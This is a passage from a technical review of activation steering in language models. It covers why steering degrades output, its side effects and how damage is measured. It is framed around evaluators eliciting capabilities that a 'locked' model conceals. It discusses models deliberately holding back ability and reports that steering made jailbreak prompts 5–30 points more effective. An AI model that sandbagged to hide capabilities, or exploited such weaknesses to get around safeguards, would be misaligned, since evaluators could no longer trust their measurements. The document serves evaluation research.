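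Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. This follows almost directly from their assumption that the model already matches its training data, since any change to a perfect prediction makes it worse. Steering can still raise the score on a particular task. If the correct answer follows the question in only 20% of the training text, raising its probability to 53% increases the cross-entropy but improves the answers. Eliciting a hidden ability means finding a case like this, where the model's usual output isn't the best it can produce.

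### When the prompt stops mattering

Unlike the simplified model, real transformers rescale the activation to a standard size before each block of a layer and again before the final output. This normalisation limits how much the later layers can add to the residual stream, while αv grows without limit as α increases. With the earlier steering vector v = (3, 4) and α = 100, the activation (2, 1) becomes (302, 401) and (−5, 0) becomes (295, 400). Both results point almost exactly along v, and rescaling removes most of the difference in their lengths, so the model will produce nearly the same output for two quite different prompts.

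Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that when a standard transformer is steered at every token position, increasing the steering strength α makes the next-token probabilities converge to a distribution that depends on the steering vector v and no longer on the prompt. Cross-entropy then stops rising, because the output can't become any less related to the text. Such a model would give the same answer to every question, so it would score about 25% on a balanced four-option test regardless of its capabilities. Phi-3 Mini's preference for option C under strong refusal steering may be an early stage of the same process, though O'Brien and colleagues did not test that explanation.

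### The check on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. The others were versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They built steering vectors for twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine, and mostly steered every position of the prompt.

With steering at middle and late layers, token probabilities rose, peaked and fell as the theory predicts, and a few tokens dominated at high strengths. At a steering strength of α = 200, the most likely tokens when steering towards joy included "happiness" and "ecstatic". On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was lowest near α = 0, rose on both sides and then levelled off. MMLU accuracy also fell as α increased when the model was steered towards evil.

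The predictions were less accurate for whole concepts. The researchers sampled texts at each strength and used a judge model to check whether the concept was present, accepting any related word even if the text made no sense. The resulting curve was S-shaped more often than not, but steering early layers gave erratic results. In some cases, a punctuation mark became the most likely token over a range of strengths, and the text degenerated. For evil in Gemma 3 1B, the curve rose, dipped and rose again because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter instruction to the judge removed most of the early rise.

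The theory also predicts the shape of the curves better than it predicts which tokens will dominate. At the final layer, the tokens that took over were the ones with extreme values of M, but at intermediate layers, where people usually steer, they generally weren't. The theory covers only one token at a time, whereas most tests require the model to write an answer.

### Leaving the region seen in training

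The reweighting formula assumes that the rest of the model can process every activation equally well. A common alternative explanation is that natural activations occupy only a small part of activation space, often called the activation manifold. Strong steering would then fail because it pushes activations far from this manifold, where later layers have never learned to process them.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops a quantitative version of this idea. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct questions with two prepared answers, one expressing the target concept and one expressing its opposite. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities measures preference for the concept. Their sum measures utility, the paper's term for the model's tendency to give a coherent and relevant answer at all. As steering got stronger, preference rose roughly in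 a straight line and then flattened. Utility was highest near zero steering and declined as steering got stronger in either direction. Small changes to the model's weights, scaled up in the same way, produced similar curves.

These curves are consistent with the manifold explanation but don't establish it. Xu and colleagues assumed that later layers decode an activation less reliably the farther it is from the manifold, and fitted formulas based on this assumption to the curves. The fits were good, but the researchers didn't measure the distance. The reweighting formula predicts a similar decline without assuming a manifold, because both prepared answers lose probability as a slogan gains it. Utility measured this way also falls if the model switches to a sensible third answer.

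*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches the activation produced by no prompt. Prompts are countable because they consist of discrete tokens, so natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector will almost certainly miss all of them. A search for matching prompts in three open models also found none. This result does not prove the manifold explanation, because it addresses only whether a prompt could produce exactly the same activation.

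This result holds for a tiny α as much as for a huge one, so it can't explain why damage grows with strength. An activation can be harmlessly close to a natural one and still count as unreachable. The result does matter when steering succeeds, because Mishra and colleagues warn that producing a behaviour by steering does not show that a user could produce it with a prompt. The proof doesn't rule out such a prompt either, since two different activations can lead to the same words.

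*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It compares two ways of steering a model on simple addition over ordered concepts, such as naming the day four days after Monday. Ordinary steering moves activations in a straight line, while the alternative follows a curved surface fitted to the model's natural activations. Along the curved route, the model's answers changed smoothly and in order, and its output probabilities stayed close to those it produces without steering. Steering in a straight line moved the output probabilities far from any that the unsteered model produces.

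The researchers then searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, and found nearly the same curved path. This supports the view that the path matters as well as the distance. But days of the week have a simple, known order, whereas nobody knows in advance which curve leads to a hidden ability in, say, chemistry.

### Larger activations

Adding a vector usually changes an activation's length as well as its direction. In the two-number example, α = 1 moves (2, 1) to (5, 5), which increases the length from 2.24 to 7.07. Later layers normalise their input, so the original activation makes up a smaller share of what they process. What these layers add also makes up a smaller share of the final sum, because αv is still in it.

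*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) gives this change of scale as a reason why steering degrades performance, but doesn't measure its effect separately. In the paper's tests on Gemma-2-9B-IT, plain addition steered the model successfully 30–40% of the time but lowered performance by 10–20%. Angular Steering, which rotates the activation and keeps its length, maintained performance but succeeded less than 10% of the time. The comparison can't show that keeping the length prevented the damage, because Angular Steering also had much less effect on its target.

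### Errors that build up during an answer

A language model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own output. If steering distorts one token, the model predicts the next from text that includes the error, while steering disturbs it again. An error early in a calculation could therefore spoil everything after it, even if the disturbance at each step is small.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, tested whether steering every token is necessary. They randomly chose whether to add the vector at each token. When they steered Gemma-2 2B away from toxic language, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the proportion of tokens steered. Much of this damage seems avoidable, judging by Llama 3.1 8B, where steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Steering towards fear or sadness needed about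 70% of the tokens to achieve three-quarters of the full effect.

This is only indirect evidence that errors build up. Steering more tokens also increases the total disturbance, which could do more harm even if errors didn't carry over from one token to the next. One could separate these explanations by steering a fixed number of tokens and varying how much text the model writes afterwards.

Earlier work on Mistral 7B also found that steering needn't continue at full strength. In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) steered the outputs of the attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. When they asked in English for two types of desert and steered towards Italian, a constant strength of 1 gave a fluent Italian answer, while a constant strength of 4 gave Italian words that made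 no sense. Steering only the first token produced "Due", Italian for "two", but the model then continued as if it were the English word, with "to the arid climate", so some steering after the first token was evidently necessary in this case.

### Directions that cost more to disturb

Pushing an activation by the same distance can do very different amounts of harm depending on the direction, because a model's features are not spread evenly through activation space. If many features lie close together, a push towards them changes all of them at once. Nguyen and colleagues define collateral damage as the expected squared change along features other than the target:

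D = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Here h is the original activation, x is the steered one, and Σ is a matrix that sets the penalty for moving in each direction. Suppose Σ is a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1. A move of length 2 then has a penalty of 9 × 4 = 36 along the first axis and 1 × 4 = 4 along the second. The researchers can't list every feature in a real model, so they estimate Σ by averaging hhᵀ over ordinary text.

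In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, collateral damage and accuracy had a correlation below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. This is less informative than it looks, because stronger steering tends to both increase collateral damage and reduce accuracy, and many other measures of disturbance would probably correlate with accuracy too. A better test would compare different directions at the same steering strength.

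This account also conflicts with the manifold explanation about which directions are harmful. When Σ is estimated from activations, it heavily penalizes moves along directions where natural activations are large. Moves off the manifold follow directions where natural activations hardly vary, and Σ penalizes these only lightly unless the average activation is large there. Both kinds of move could be harmful, the first by changing features the model needs and the second by producing activations it can't process. If so, a method that avoids one kind could still make the other.

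### What the remedies preserve

Restoring the norm means rescaling each steered activation to its original length. In the two-number example, (5, 5) becomes about (1.58, 1.58). Rescaling keeps the steering vector from overwhelming what later layers add, but the activation still points in a new direction. As α grows, that direction approaches that of v, whatever the prompt was. If the evaluator steers every position, strong steering therefore still erases the information about the prompt, even though the activations have a normal length.

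Clamping avoids the overshoot that addition causes when the concept is already present, but it doesn't prevent damage from the chosen value itself, as the losses in Phi-3 Mini showed. Eshraghi and colleagues applied norm preservation, clamping and a penalty on repeated words with all their steering methods, and perplexity and repetition still rose as they steered more tokens.

Geometry-aware methods choose the new activation based on how the model's activations are arranged. One such method, COAST (Nguyen and colleagues), fixes the activation's length and its cosine similarity to the target direction, then searches for the point that meets both conditions with the least collateral damage. Ordinary rotation takes the shortest route to the required similarity, which is best only if moving the same distance in any direction does the same damage. At the same success rate as plain addition, COAST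 kept accuracy up to 20% higher. This comparison is fairer than the one with Angular Steering because it holds the success rate constant, but we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from the geometry, since COAST also preserves the activation's length.

COAST may give little protection to the ability an evaluator is looking for. It protects directions according to their importance in a sample of text, and a skill the model rarely uses will hardly affect the average over general text. Nguyen and colleagues allow Σ to come from text about a particular subject, which could help if the evaluator knows the subject and the model uses the skill when processing text about it.

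*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, on a language model's activations and uses it to keep steered activations close to natural ones. This can restore fluent text without restoring the correct answer, because an activation can be natural and still be wrong for the question.

Other methods change the steering strength while the model writes. Scalena and colleagues tried reducing it steadily to zero over the answer. This kept the effect with lower perplexity than constant steering, but perplexity still rose considerably at high strengths when they steered for safety or formality. They then developed a method that compares the next-token probabilities without steering and with strong steering, and sets α according to the difference, up to a maximum of 2. When steering would barely change the next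 token, α falls close to zero. In practice, α usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens, and in most cases this method gave the best balance between effect and fluency. However, any large difference in probabilities raises α, including one caused by steering towards a wrong answer.

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong et al., 2025) adjusts the steering strength according to how far the input lies within the normal distribution of activations, and reports coherent text without collapse. Such a limit prevents extreme steering, but it could also keep a test from finding a capability if a locked model responds only above some threshold.

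Reducing the steering strength as the model writes helps most with long answers, where the first tokens can set the course of the answer and the model can write the rest with little interference. In a multiple-choice test that asks for a single letter, the first token is the whole answer, so the model produces it under full-strength steering.

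## What else does steering change besides its target?

Steering can change behaviour it wasn't meant to affect, even when the model's text stays fluent. For example, when Anthropic steered Claude with an anti-abortion feature, its answers about immigration also shifted. Researchers long knew of such off-target effects mostly from isolated cases. In 2026, two studies measured them on a large scale, one across pairs of behaviours and the other across steering methods. Both found many side effects in text that was still readable.

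### A matrix of side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, listed 67 behaviours a chat model may show, such as giving examples, admitting uncertainty, asking for clarification and refusing risky requests. They steered one behaviour at a time in three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B) and measured all 67 each time. The results form a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

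Each steering vector was a difference of means from about 50 pairs of prompts. The researchers used a vector only if it significantly changed its target behaviour in the intended direction, which left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. Behaviours that they could not steer stayed in the matrix as columns.

For each vector, they then looked for the widest range of steering strengths at which no sampled text degenerated. A text counted as degenerate if it repeated itself too much or if its perplexity under the unsteered model rose by more than 20%. This step matters because a model that writes gibberish will score differently on almost every behaviour, and those changes would be weak evidence of how the behaviours are connected.

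The experiment tested each vector at five evenly spaced strengths within its range. At each strength, the model answered 96 prompts four times each. The prompts covered situations from vague requests and broken code to angry customers and borderline-harmful questions. In total, each model produced about 128,000 answers. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer on every behaviour, usually from 1 to 4.

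Each entry in the matrix comes from fitting a straight line, for each prompt, to the judge's scores at the different strengths. Suppose the researchers steer towards brevity at strengths of −0.04, −0.02, 0, 0.02 and 0.04, and the average scores for giving examples are 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. The slope is −0.1/0.02 = −5. Multiplying it by the width of the range, 0.08, gives a total change of −0.4 points. In general,

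Δ(A, B) = (width of A's range) × (average slope of B's score when steering A)

Steering strengths do not carry over well from one model to another, even when they are measured relative to activation length. Ong and colleagues scaled each vector to length 1 and multiplied it by the typical activation length at the steered layer. They began to see degenerate text at relative strengths of 0.06 or less on either side of zero in Gemma-3-4B and 0.1 or less in Gemma-3-12B, but at 0.3 to 0.8 in Qwen. The Eiffel Tower feature in Llama worked best at about 0.5. An evaluator who started at 0.5 with either Gemma model would be using at least five times the strength at which the text began to degenerate.

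### How common the side effects are

After a correction for the thousands of pairs tested, between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and in the two larger models a tenth of the significant effects exceeded about 0.76 points. The number of side effects varied widely between behaviours. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative (volunteering suggestions the user did not ask for) changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

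The effects seem to come from the particular directions used rather than from disturbing the model's activations in general. Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This control covered only six entries of the matrix and one random seed, but a larger study discussed below found something similar.

The reliability of the effect sizes depends on the judge. A second judge from another model family ranked the answers in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. Agreement with human ratings was weaker. One of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the correlation reached the intended 0.70 for only four of them. The finding that side effects are widespread probably holds, since the matrix also came out similar when the researchers rebuilt it from separate halves of the prompts,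 but any single entry could be inaccurate.

### Elaboration against terseness

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix in all three models. It ranges from long explanations with examples, background and volunteered next steps to short, punchy answers limited to the question. Many vectors with quite different labels shift responses along this range. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92 points and the score for initiative by 0.90. Steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the initiative score by 1.09.

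Ong and colleagues found evidence that the side effects do not arise simply because the judge gives long answers higher marks on everything. In answers from the unsteered models, the strongest pattern explained only 9 to 10% of the variance, so the 67 ratings do not normally rise and fall together. A model based on answer length explained at most 19% of the side effects. The dominant pattern also remained after the researchers adjusted the scores for the judge's usual response to length.

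About half of the significant effects are due more to other factors than to elaboration, and the link between elaboration and safety behaviours differs between model families. In Qwen, strictness about refusing was closely tied to the elaboration pattern, but in the Gemma models the safety behaviours varied mostly for other reasons. Researchers therefore have to check each model to find out whether a vector that shortens answers also changes how cautious the model is.

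### Why similar vectors don't have similar effects

One way to predict side effects is to compare steering vectors. If the vectors for two behaviors, A and B, point in nearly the same direction, steering toward A should also increase B. Researchers usually measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Steering's side effects often depend on which of two traits is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had opposite signs like this. A symmetric measure such as cosine similarity can't predict both effects in these cases, because it gives the same value in both directions.

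Even with those pairs excluded, plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. The best refinement also differed between models, and researchers would need the finished matrix to know which to pick. A common safety check is to treat a vector's low similarity to the refusal direction as reassuring, but Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the measured effect on refusal.

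### Forecasting the direction of a side effect

Their own forecast treats the two behaviours differently. The steered behaviour A is represented by its steering vector v. For the measured behaviour B, they trained a linear probe r, a set of weights that predicts the judge's score for B from the model's activations a few layers later. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts activations at the later layer from activations at the steered one. The forecast is

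predicted effect of A on B = (Wv)·r

Suppose steering toward A adds (1, 0), and W predicts that this becomes (0.5, 1) at the later layer. If the probe for B is (−1, 1), its dot product with the predicted change is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so B should increase. Using the original vector instead would give −1 and predict a decrease. Steering toward B and measuring A uses a different vector and a different probe, so the forecast for A can have the opposite sign.

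Both parts need only ordinary text from the unsteered model (1,288 to 2,039 answers). For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

The forecast ranked side effects better than plain cosine similarity did. Its predictions correlated with measured effects at 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Its advantage in predicting the direction of side effects is less clear. Cosine similarity was right about direction in 66 to 75% of cases in its own top tenth of predictions, and in a matched comparison the difference between the two methods could have been chance. The forecast also works for behaviours that nobody has managed to steer.

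The forecast is much weaker at finding the largest effects. The 10% of effects it predicted to be largest included only about a fifth of the 10% that were largest when measured, though its predicted direction for those was right at least 90% of the time. The size of a side effect depended mostly on which behaviour was measured, since some behaviours shift no matter what is steered. A list of these sensitive behaviours, taken from earlier measurements, identified large effects better than the forecast did.

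### Comparing methods with a plain prompt

The matrix covers one steering method. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, including prompting and fine-tuning as baselines. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, has 15 metrics. One rates how clearly the answer expresses the target concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, instruction following, truthfulness, social bias and safety. The other three measure transfer to other languages and dependence on training data.

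The researchers combined the eleven side effects into a composite score by dividing each loss by the range of its scale and averaging the results. A composite of 0.12 means the metrics got worse by an average of 12% of their ranges. Gains count as negative losses, so an improvement on one metric can cancel damage on another.

The main baseline was a short instruction, written by another language model for each concept and placed before the question. Every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than this prompt also had more composite side effects. The strongest competitor, A-PSR, which learns vectors for every layer and varies their strength from token to token, expressed concepts more strongly than the prompt but had composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12 in the two models. The result hardly depends on giving the metrics equal weight. Yang and colleagues drew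 a million random sets of weights, and in over 99.8% of them no method beat the prompt on both concept expression and side effects. When the weights were concentrated on a few metrics, this was true of 89% of sets for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

This comparison is a good reason to try prompts first when testing for a capability. It doesn't show that steering is pointless when a model doesn't follow its prompt, because the task was to work a concept into an answer, which these models will do when prompted to.

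### Fluent but beside the point

For a capability test, the separate fluency and relevance scores are more informative than the composite. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B on English questions, with each method at the strength that best balanced concept, relevance and fluency. All three scores run from 0 to 2. The relevance judge checked only whether the answer was on the question's topic.

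| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| A-PSR (learned, all layers) | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RePS (learned from preferences) | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| ReFT-r1 (learned, one direction) | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |

Steering with ReFT-r1 lowered the answers' relevance by nearly half of its scale and their fluency by about a tenth of its scale. The answers were still mostly readable, but many had drifted from the question. Difference of means reduced relevance almost three times as much as fluency. Some weaker methods reduced fluency more than relevance, including one based on the main direction of variation in the activations, which lowered relevance by 0.11 points and fluency by 0.17.

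Part of the drift comes from the training examples. For the positive examples, the researchers asked a model to bring in the concept even if the result was not fully coherent. The fixed prompt includes a similar instruction to mention the concept even when it is unrelated to the question, and it also made answers less relevant but left them fluent. A vector built from on-topic examples might cause less drift.

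Yang and colleagues also tested a control vector, computed as a difference of means after shuffling the examples' labels. It lowered relevance and fluency by less than 0.03 points in both models. This agrees with the small random-direction test in the 67-behaviour study and suggests that, at such strengths, the drift comes from what the vector represents.

### When weak steering helps

Some weak interventions improved scores they did not target. On Gemma-2-2B, certain concept vectors slightly raised accuracy on MMLU, and reversing those vectors removed the gain or lowered accuracy below the unsteered level. If the gains came from a small random disturbance, the reversed vectors should have helped too, so Yang and colleagues attribute them to a connection between the concept and the ability that the benchmark measures.

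Ordinary concept vectors can produce a small gain even in a model that nobody has locked, so a small gain doesn't show that a model had a hidden capability.

### Three kinds of specificity

An intervention is specific if it changes its target and little else. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three requirements. General specificity means that the intervention preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves closely related behaviours, and robust specificity means that it still does so on unusual inputs, such as adversarial prompts.

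They tested these requirements on over-refusal, the tendency of safety-trained models to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They wanted the model to answer these requests and still refuse harmful ones. They used five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built the vectors to preserve refusals of harmful requests and chose the steering strength that best separated the two kinds of request.

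As with Anthropic's features, steering in Goyal and Daumé's tests did damage that benchmark scores did not show. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering with a vector from a linear probe raised the share of harmless requests answered from 84% to 94%. MMLU accuracy did not change, and accuracy on school mathematics rose by 2 points. But the safety score on plain harmful requests fell from 0.97 to 0.87. When known jailbreak prompts (texts written to get around a model's safeguards) were placed before the harmful requests, steering lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.25. Every steering method made jailbreaks more effective on every model, by 5 to 30 points.

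General specificity was weaker than the summary of the results suggests. MMLU accuracy fell by 7 or 8 points in a few cases and by 29 points in another. Of these drops, the researchers found only the 29-point one statistically significant.

Goyal and Daumé suggest a reason for the failure under jailbreaks. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak lie close to harmless ones, so steering towards answering harmless requests also affects the jailbroken ones. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the plot leaves out most of the activation space.

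Steering's side effects can grow when the prompts change language, even without an adversary. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues chose a steering strength on English questions and reused it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In Gemma-2-2B, most of the 13 methods that worked well enough to compare kept their effect on the concept, but relevance fell further than in English for 11 of them and fluency for 9. With HyperSteer, which uses a second network to generate the vectors, the loss of relevance rose from 0.34 to 0.72. A strength that looks safe on the prompts used to choose it may therefore be too high for the test questions.

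### Stable reasoning scores

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, give the best evidence that reasoning can survive steering. They steered three small open models to be more willing to answer harmful questions, less prone to hallucinate or less biased, using five methods. They then measured the changes on 17 datasets. Their summary measure, entanglement, is the root mean square of the changes on the n datasets that were not the target:

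entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)²]

If scores on three datasets don't change and the score on a fourth changes by 20 points, the entanglement is √(400/4) = 10 points. Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling and gives large changes more weight than a simple average would.

Entanglement was below 2% for reasoning in all cases. It was highest for social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging the conversation, and for moral and political judgements. The direction of a side effect could also differ between models. For example, steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right.

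The stable reasoning scores are encouraging, but the tests were fairly lenient. Siu and colleagues screened candidate vectors by how much each one changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions, which probably removed some of the more disruptive ones. Both reasoning tests also used multiple-choice questions, so a change in the model's explanations would hardly have affected the score. Reasoning and knowledge scores don't always stay stable under steering. The refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini lowered its MMLU score by 10 points at the feature's best setting.

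### What a fine-tuned model suppresses

Nearly all the models in these studies had been fine-tuned to be useful assistants, which may itself affect how precisely steering works. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares the effects of steering away from social stereotypes in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, and in fine-tuned ones. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned models, a difference that did not show up in a combined score.

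The paper's hypothesis is that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning they bunch together along fewer directions. Unrelated behaviours would then share directions, so steering against one would also affect the others. This is still a hypothesis, and the evidence comes only from social bias. If it held more widely, it would matter a good deal for capability tests, because locked models are fine-tuned, as are most of the systems evaluators want to test.

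### How a side effect could hide a capability

None of these studies steered a model that was concealing an ability, and most of the 67 behaviours concern how a model answers rather than whether it is right. Applying their results to capability tests is therefore an inference, based on what many tasks require besides knowledge. The model has to work through the steps, commit to an answer and stay on the question, and steering can change each of these while the text remains fluent.

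Terseness is the off-target effect most likely to hide a capability, because so many vectors make answers shorter. For example, a locked model might score 20% on a set of mathematics problems but be able to score 70% if it stopped holding back and wrote out its working. A steering vector makes it stop holding back but also makes its answers brief, and without the working it gets only 25% right. The evaluator sees clear, grammatical answers and a gain of 5 points, and concludes that the model has little hidden capability. A vector that adds caution could also hide the capability by making the model hedge or decline, and one that reduces relevance could do so by making the model write well about something else.

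The effect sizes in the matrix suggest that this will not happen with every vector. A typical side effect is 0.2 points on a four-point scale, which may be too small to make a correct answer wrong. The risk is greater for the largest tenth of effects and for tasks that need long answers. In a multiple-choice test scored on a single letter, brevity doesn't lower the model's score, though caution and distraction still might.

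Before running the test, an evaluator could use the forecasting method to predict whether a vector is likely to shorten answers or increase refusals. The method can't predict the vector's effect on the hidden capability, because the probe has to learn from ordinary text in which the behaviour sometimes appears, and a hidden capability doesn't appear there.

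## Which measurements notice the damage?

Steering can disrupt an answer but leave it readable, so evaluators need a way to detect this across hundreds of answers. Steering studies mostly use perplexity, benchmarks such as MMLU, instruction-following tests, or a judge model's rating of coherence. These measurements often give conflicting results. In one 2026 study, MMLU accuracy barely changed even though the steered text became nonsense. Another study found that MMLU accuracy fell by 16 points while the text stayed mostly coherent.

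### Perplexity and repetition

For a text of T tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token | the text before it))

A model's perplexity on a text is 4 if it gives every token a probability of 1/4. Maraia and colleagues measured the steered model's perplexity on ordinary text. More often, researchers measure an unsteered model's perplexity on text that the steered model wrote. This shows how unusual the text is, but unusual text isn't always bad.

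Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues tested this second use in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026). They used base and instruction-tuned versions of four models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to generate texts on 60 concepts such as carrots, kidneys and golf. They compared prompting, light fine-tuning and three steering methods. A judge model rated the fluency of each text from 0 to 2, and another model computed the text's perplexity. Over 48 combinations of model and method, the correlation between perplexity and fluency was zero.

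Perplexity can fall as a text breaks down, because steering towards a concept often ends in repetition, which is easy to predict. Among their texts, one that only repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, while a well-formed sentence about a rabbit dreaming of the sun had 17.5 and the short question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had 50.3.

The type-token ratio, a much simpler measure, did better, with a correlation with fluency of 0.81. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has ten words, six of them different, which gives 0.6. Written twice, it gives 0.3. The ratio detects loops well but misses varied nonsense, since a list of random words would score close to 1. It also tends to fall as a text gets longer, so it is safest for comparing texts of similar length. Macocco and colleagues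 doubt that it would be sensitive enough for future methods that do subtler damage.

The zero correlation probably makes perplexity look worse than it would in a sweep of strengths on a single model. It pools different models and methods, and the fine-tuned models in particular wrote ornate, fluent text with high perplexity. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered more tokens, for example, perplexity and repetition rose together. Ong and colleagues sensibly limit both, since a loop can pass the perplexity limit and word salad can pass the repetition limit.

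### Six personas and a flat MMLU curve

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest case of a benchmark missing a collapse. Izawa and colleagues steered instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a persona that expects to fail. They computed each steering vector as the mean activation over answers written under system prompts that asked for the persona, minus the mean over answers written under prompts that discouraged it. They added the vector to the residual stream at every token of the response, but not at the prompt tokens.

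A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for the persona and one for coherence. On the coherence scale, 0 means the text isn't valid English, 50 means it rambles, and 100 means the model clearly understood the question. The researchers averaged five runs of 200 answers for each persona. They also measured MMLU, perplexity and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.

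Steering either towards or away from the persona reduced coherence, but coherence fell earlier and more steeply with steering towards it. MMLU accuracy changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. In Qwen, perplexity rose about equally in both directions, so it did not reflect the asymmetry. In Llama, it followed the loss of coherence more closely. IFEval scores declined modestly, and only at higher strengths than coherence did, perhaps because a rambling answer can still meet a word-count requirement.

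In the sample answers, Qwen gave joking but usable advice on recycling when a system prompt asked for humour and no steering was applied, and the judge rated its coherence 78.3. At α = 1, jokes had replaced most of the advice and coherence was 45.6. Coherence fell to 10.7 at α = 1.5 and to 0.3 at α = 2.5, where the answer was little more than the word "like" repeated. The judge still gave that last answer 55.9 for humour, so a score for the target can stay fairly high in text that no longer means anything. Macocco and colleagues saw the same with an automatic measure of how closely a text matches a concept, which rated the looping carrot text above a sensible description of carrots.

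The coherence scores have weaknesses too. Three people compared pairs of answers and agreed with the judge 91.7% of the time, but every pair had one answer that scored above 80 and one that scored between 10 and 30. Agreement on such wide gaps is little evidence of how well the judge can tell a 75 from an 85. The researchers also noticed that low-scoring answers often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas, so the judge might have lowered some scores because of style. Style can't account for the worst examples, but it could shift the point at which coherence seems to start falling.

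### Steering three heads instead of the whole stream

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the residual stream was the wrong place to steer, because a vector taken from it contains much that is unrelated to the persona. So they looked for where the persona first arises.

The direction of the persona vector changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after the attention step of one layer (20 in Qwen, 14 in Llama), and stayed nearly constant afterward. The researchers scored each attention head in that layer by the dot product of its contribution with the attention step's overall persona vector, so heads that contributed strongly in that vector's direction scored highest. Three heads in each model scored high for every persona, although for hallucination in Qwen the researchers steered three different heads one layer earlier. Setting the outputs of the high-scoring heads to zero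 sharply lowered persona scores, while coherence and MMLU accuracy held steady.

The researchers compared places to steer by the average persona score each could reach with coherence at 80 or above. Steering three attention heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. When they steered Qwen towards humour, the score was 60.7 with three heads and 17.8 with the usual position in the residual stream.

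But the ranking of the methods depends on the measurement. When the researchers steered the models towards the three harmful personas (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), residual-stream steering sometimes reduced MMLU and IFEval accuracy less than steering the heads did. An evaluator who checked only MMLU could have picked the method that damaged the text more. Steering the heads may also be hard to adapt to capability tests, because the three heads control style, and a hidden skill in mathematics need not pass through any small set of heads. Even for style, the relevant heads were spread over several layers in two larger models that the researchers tried.

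### When MMLU falls and the text holds

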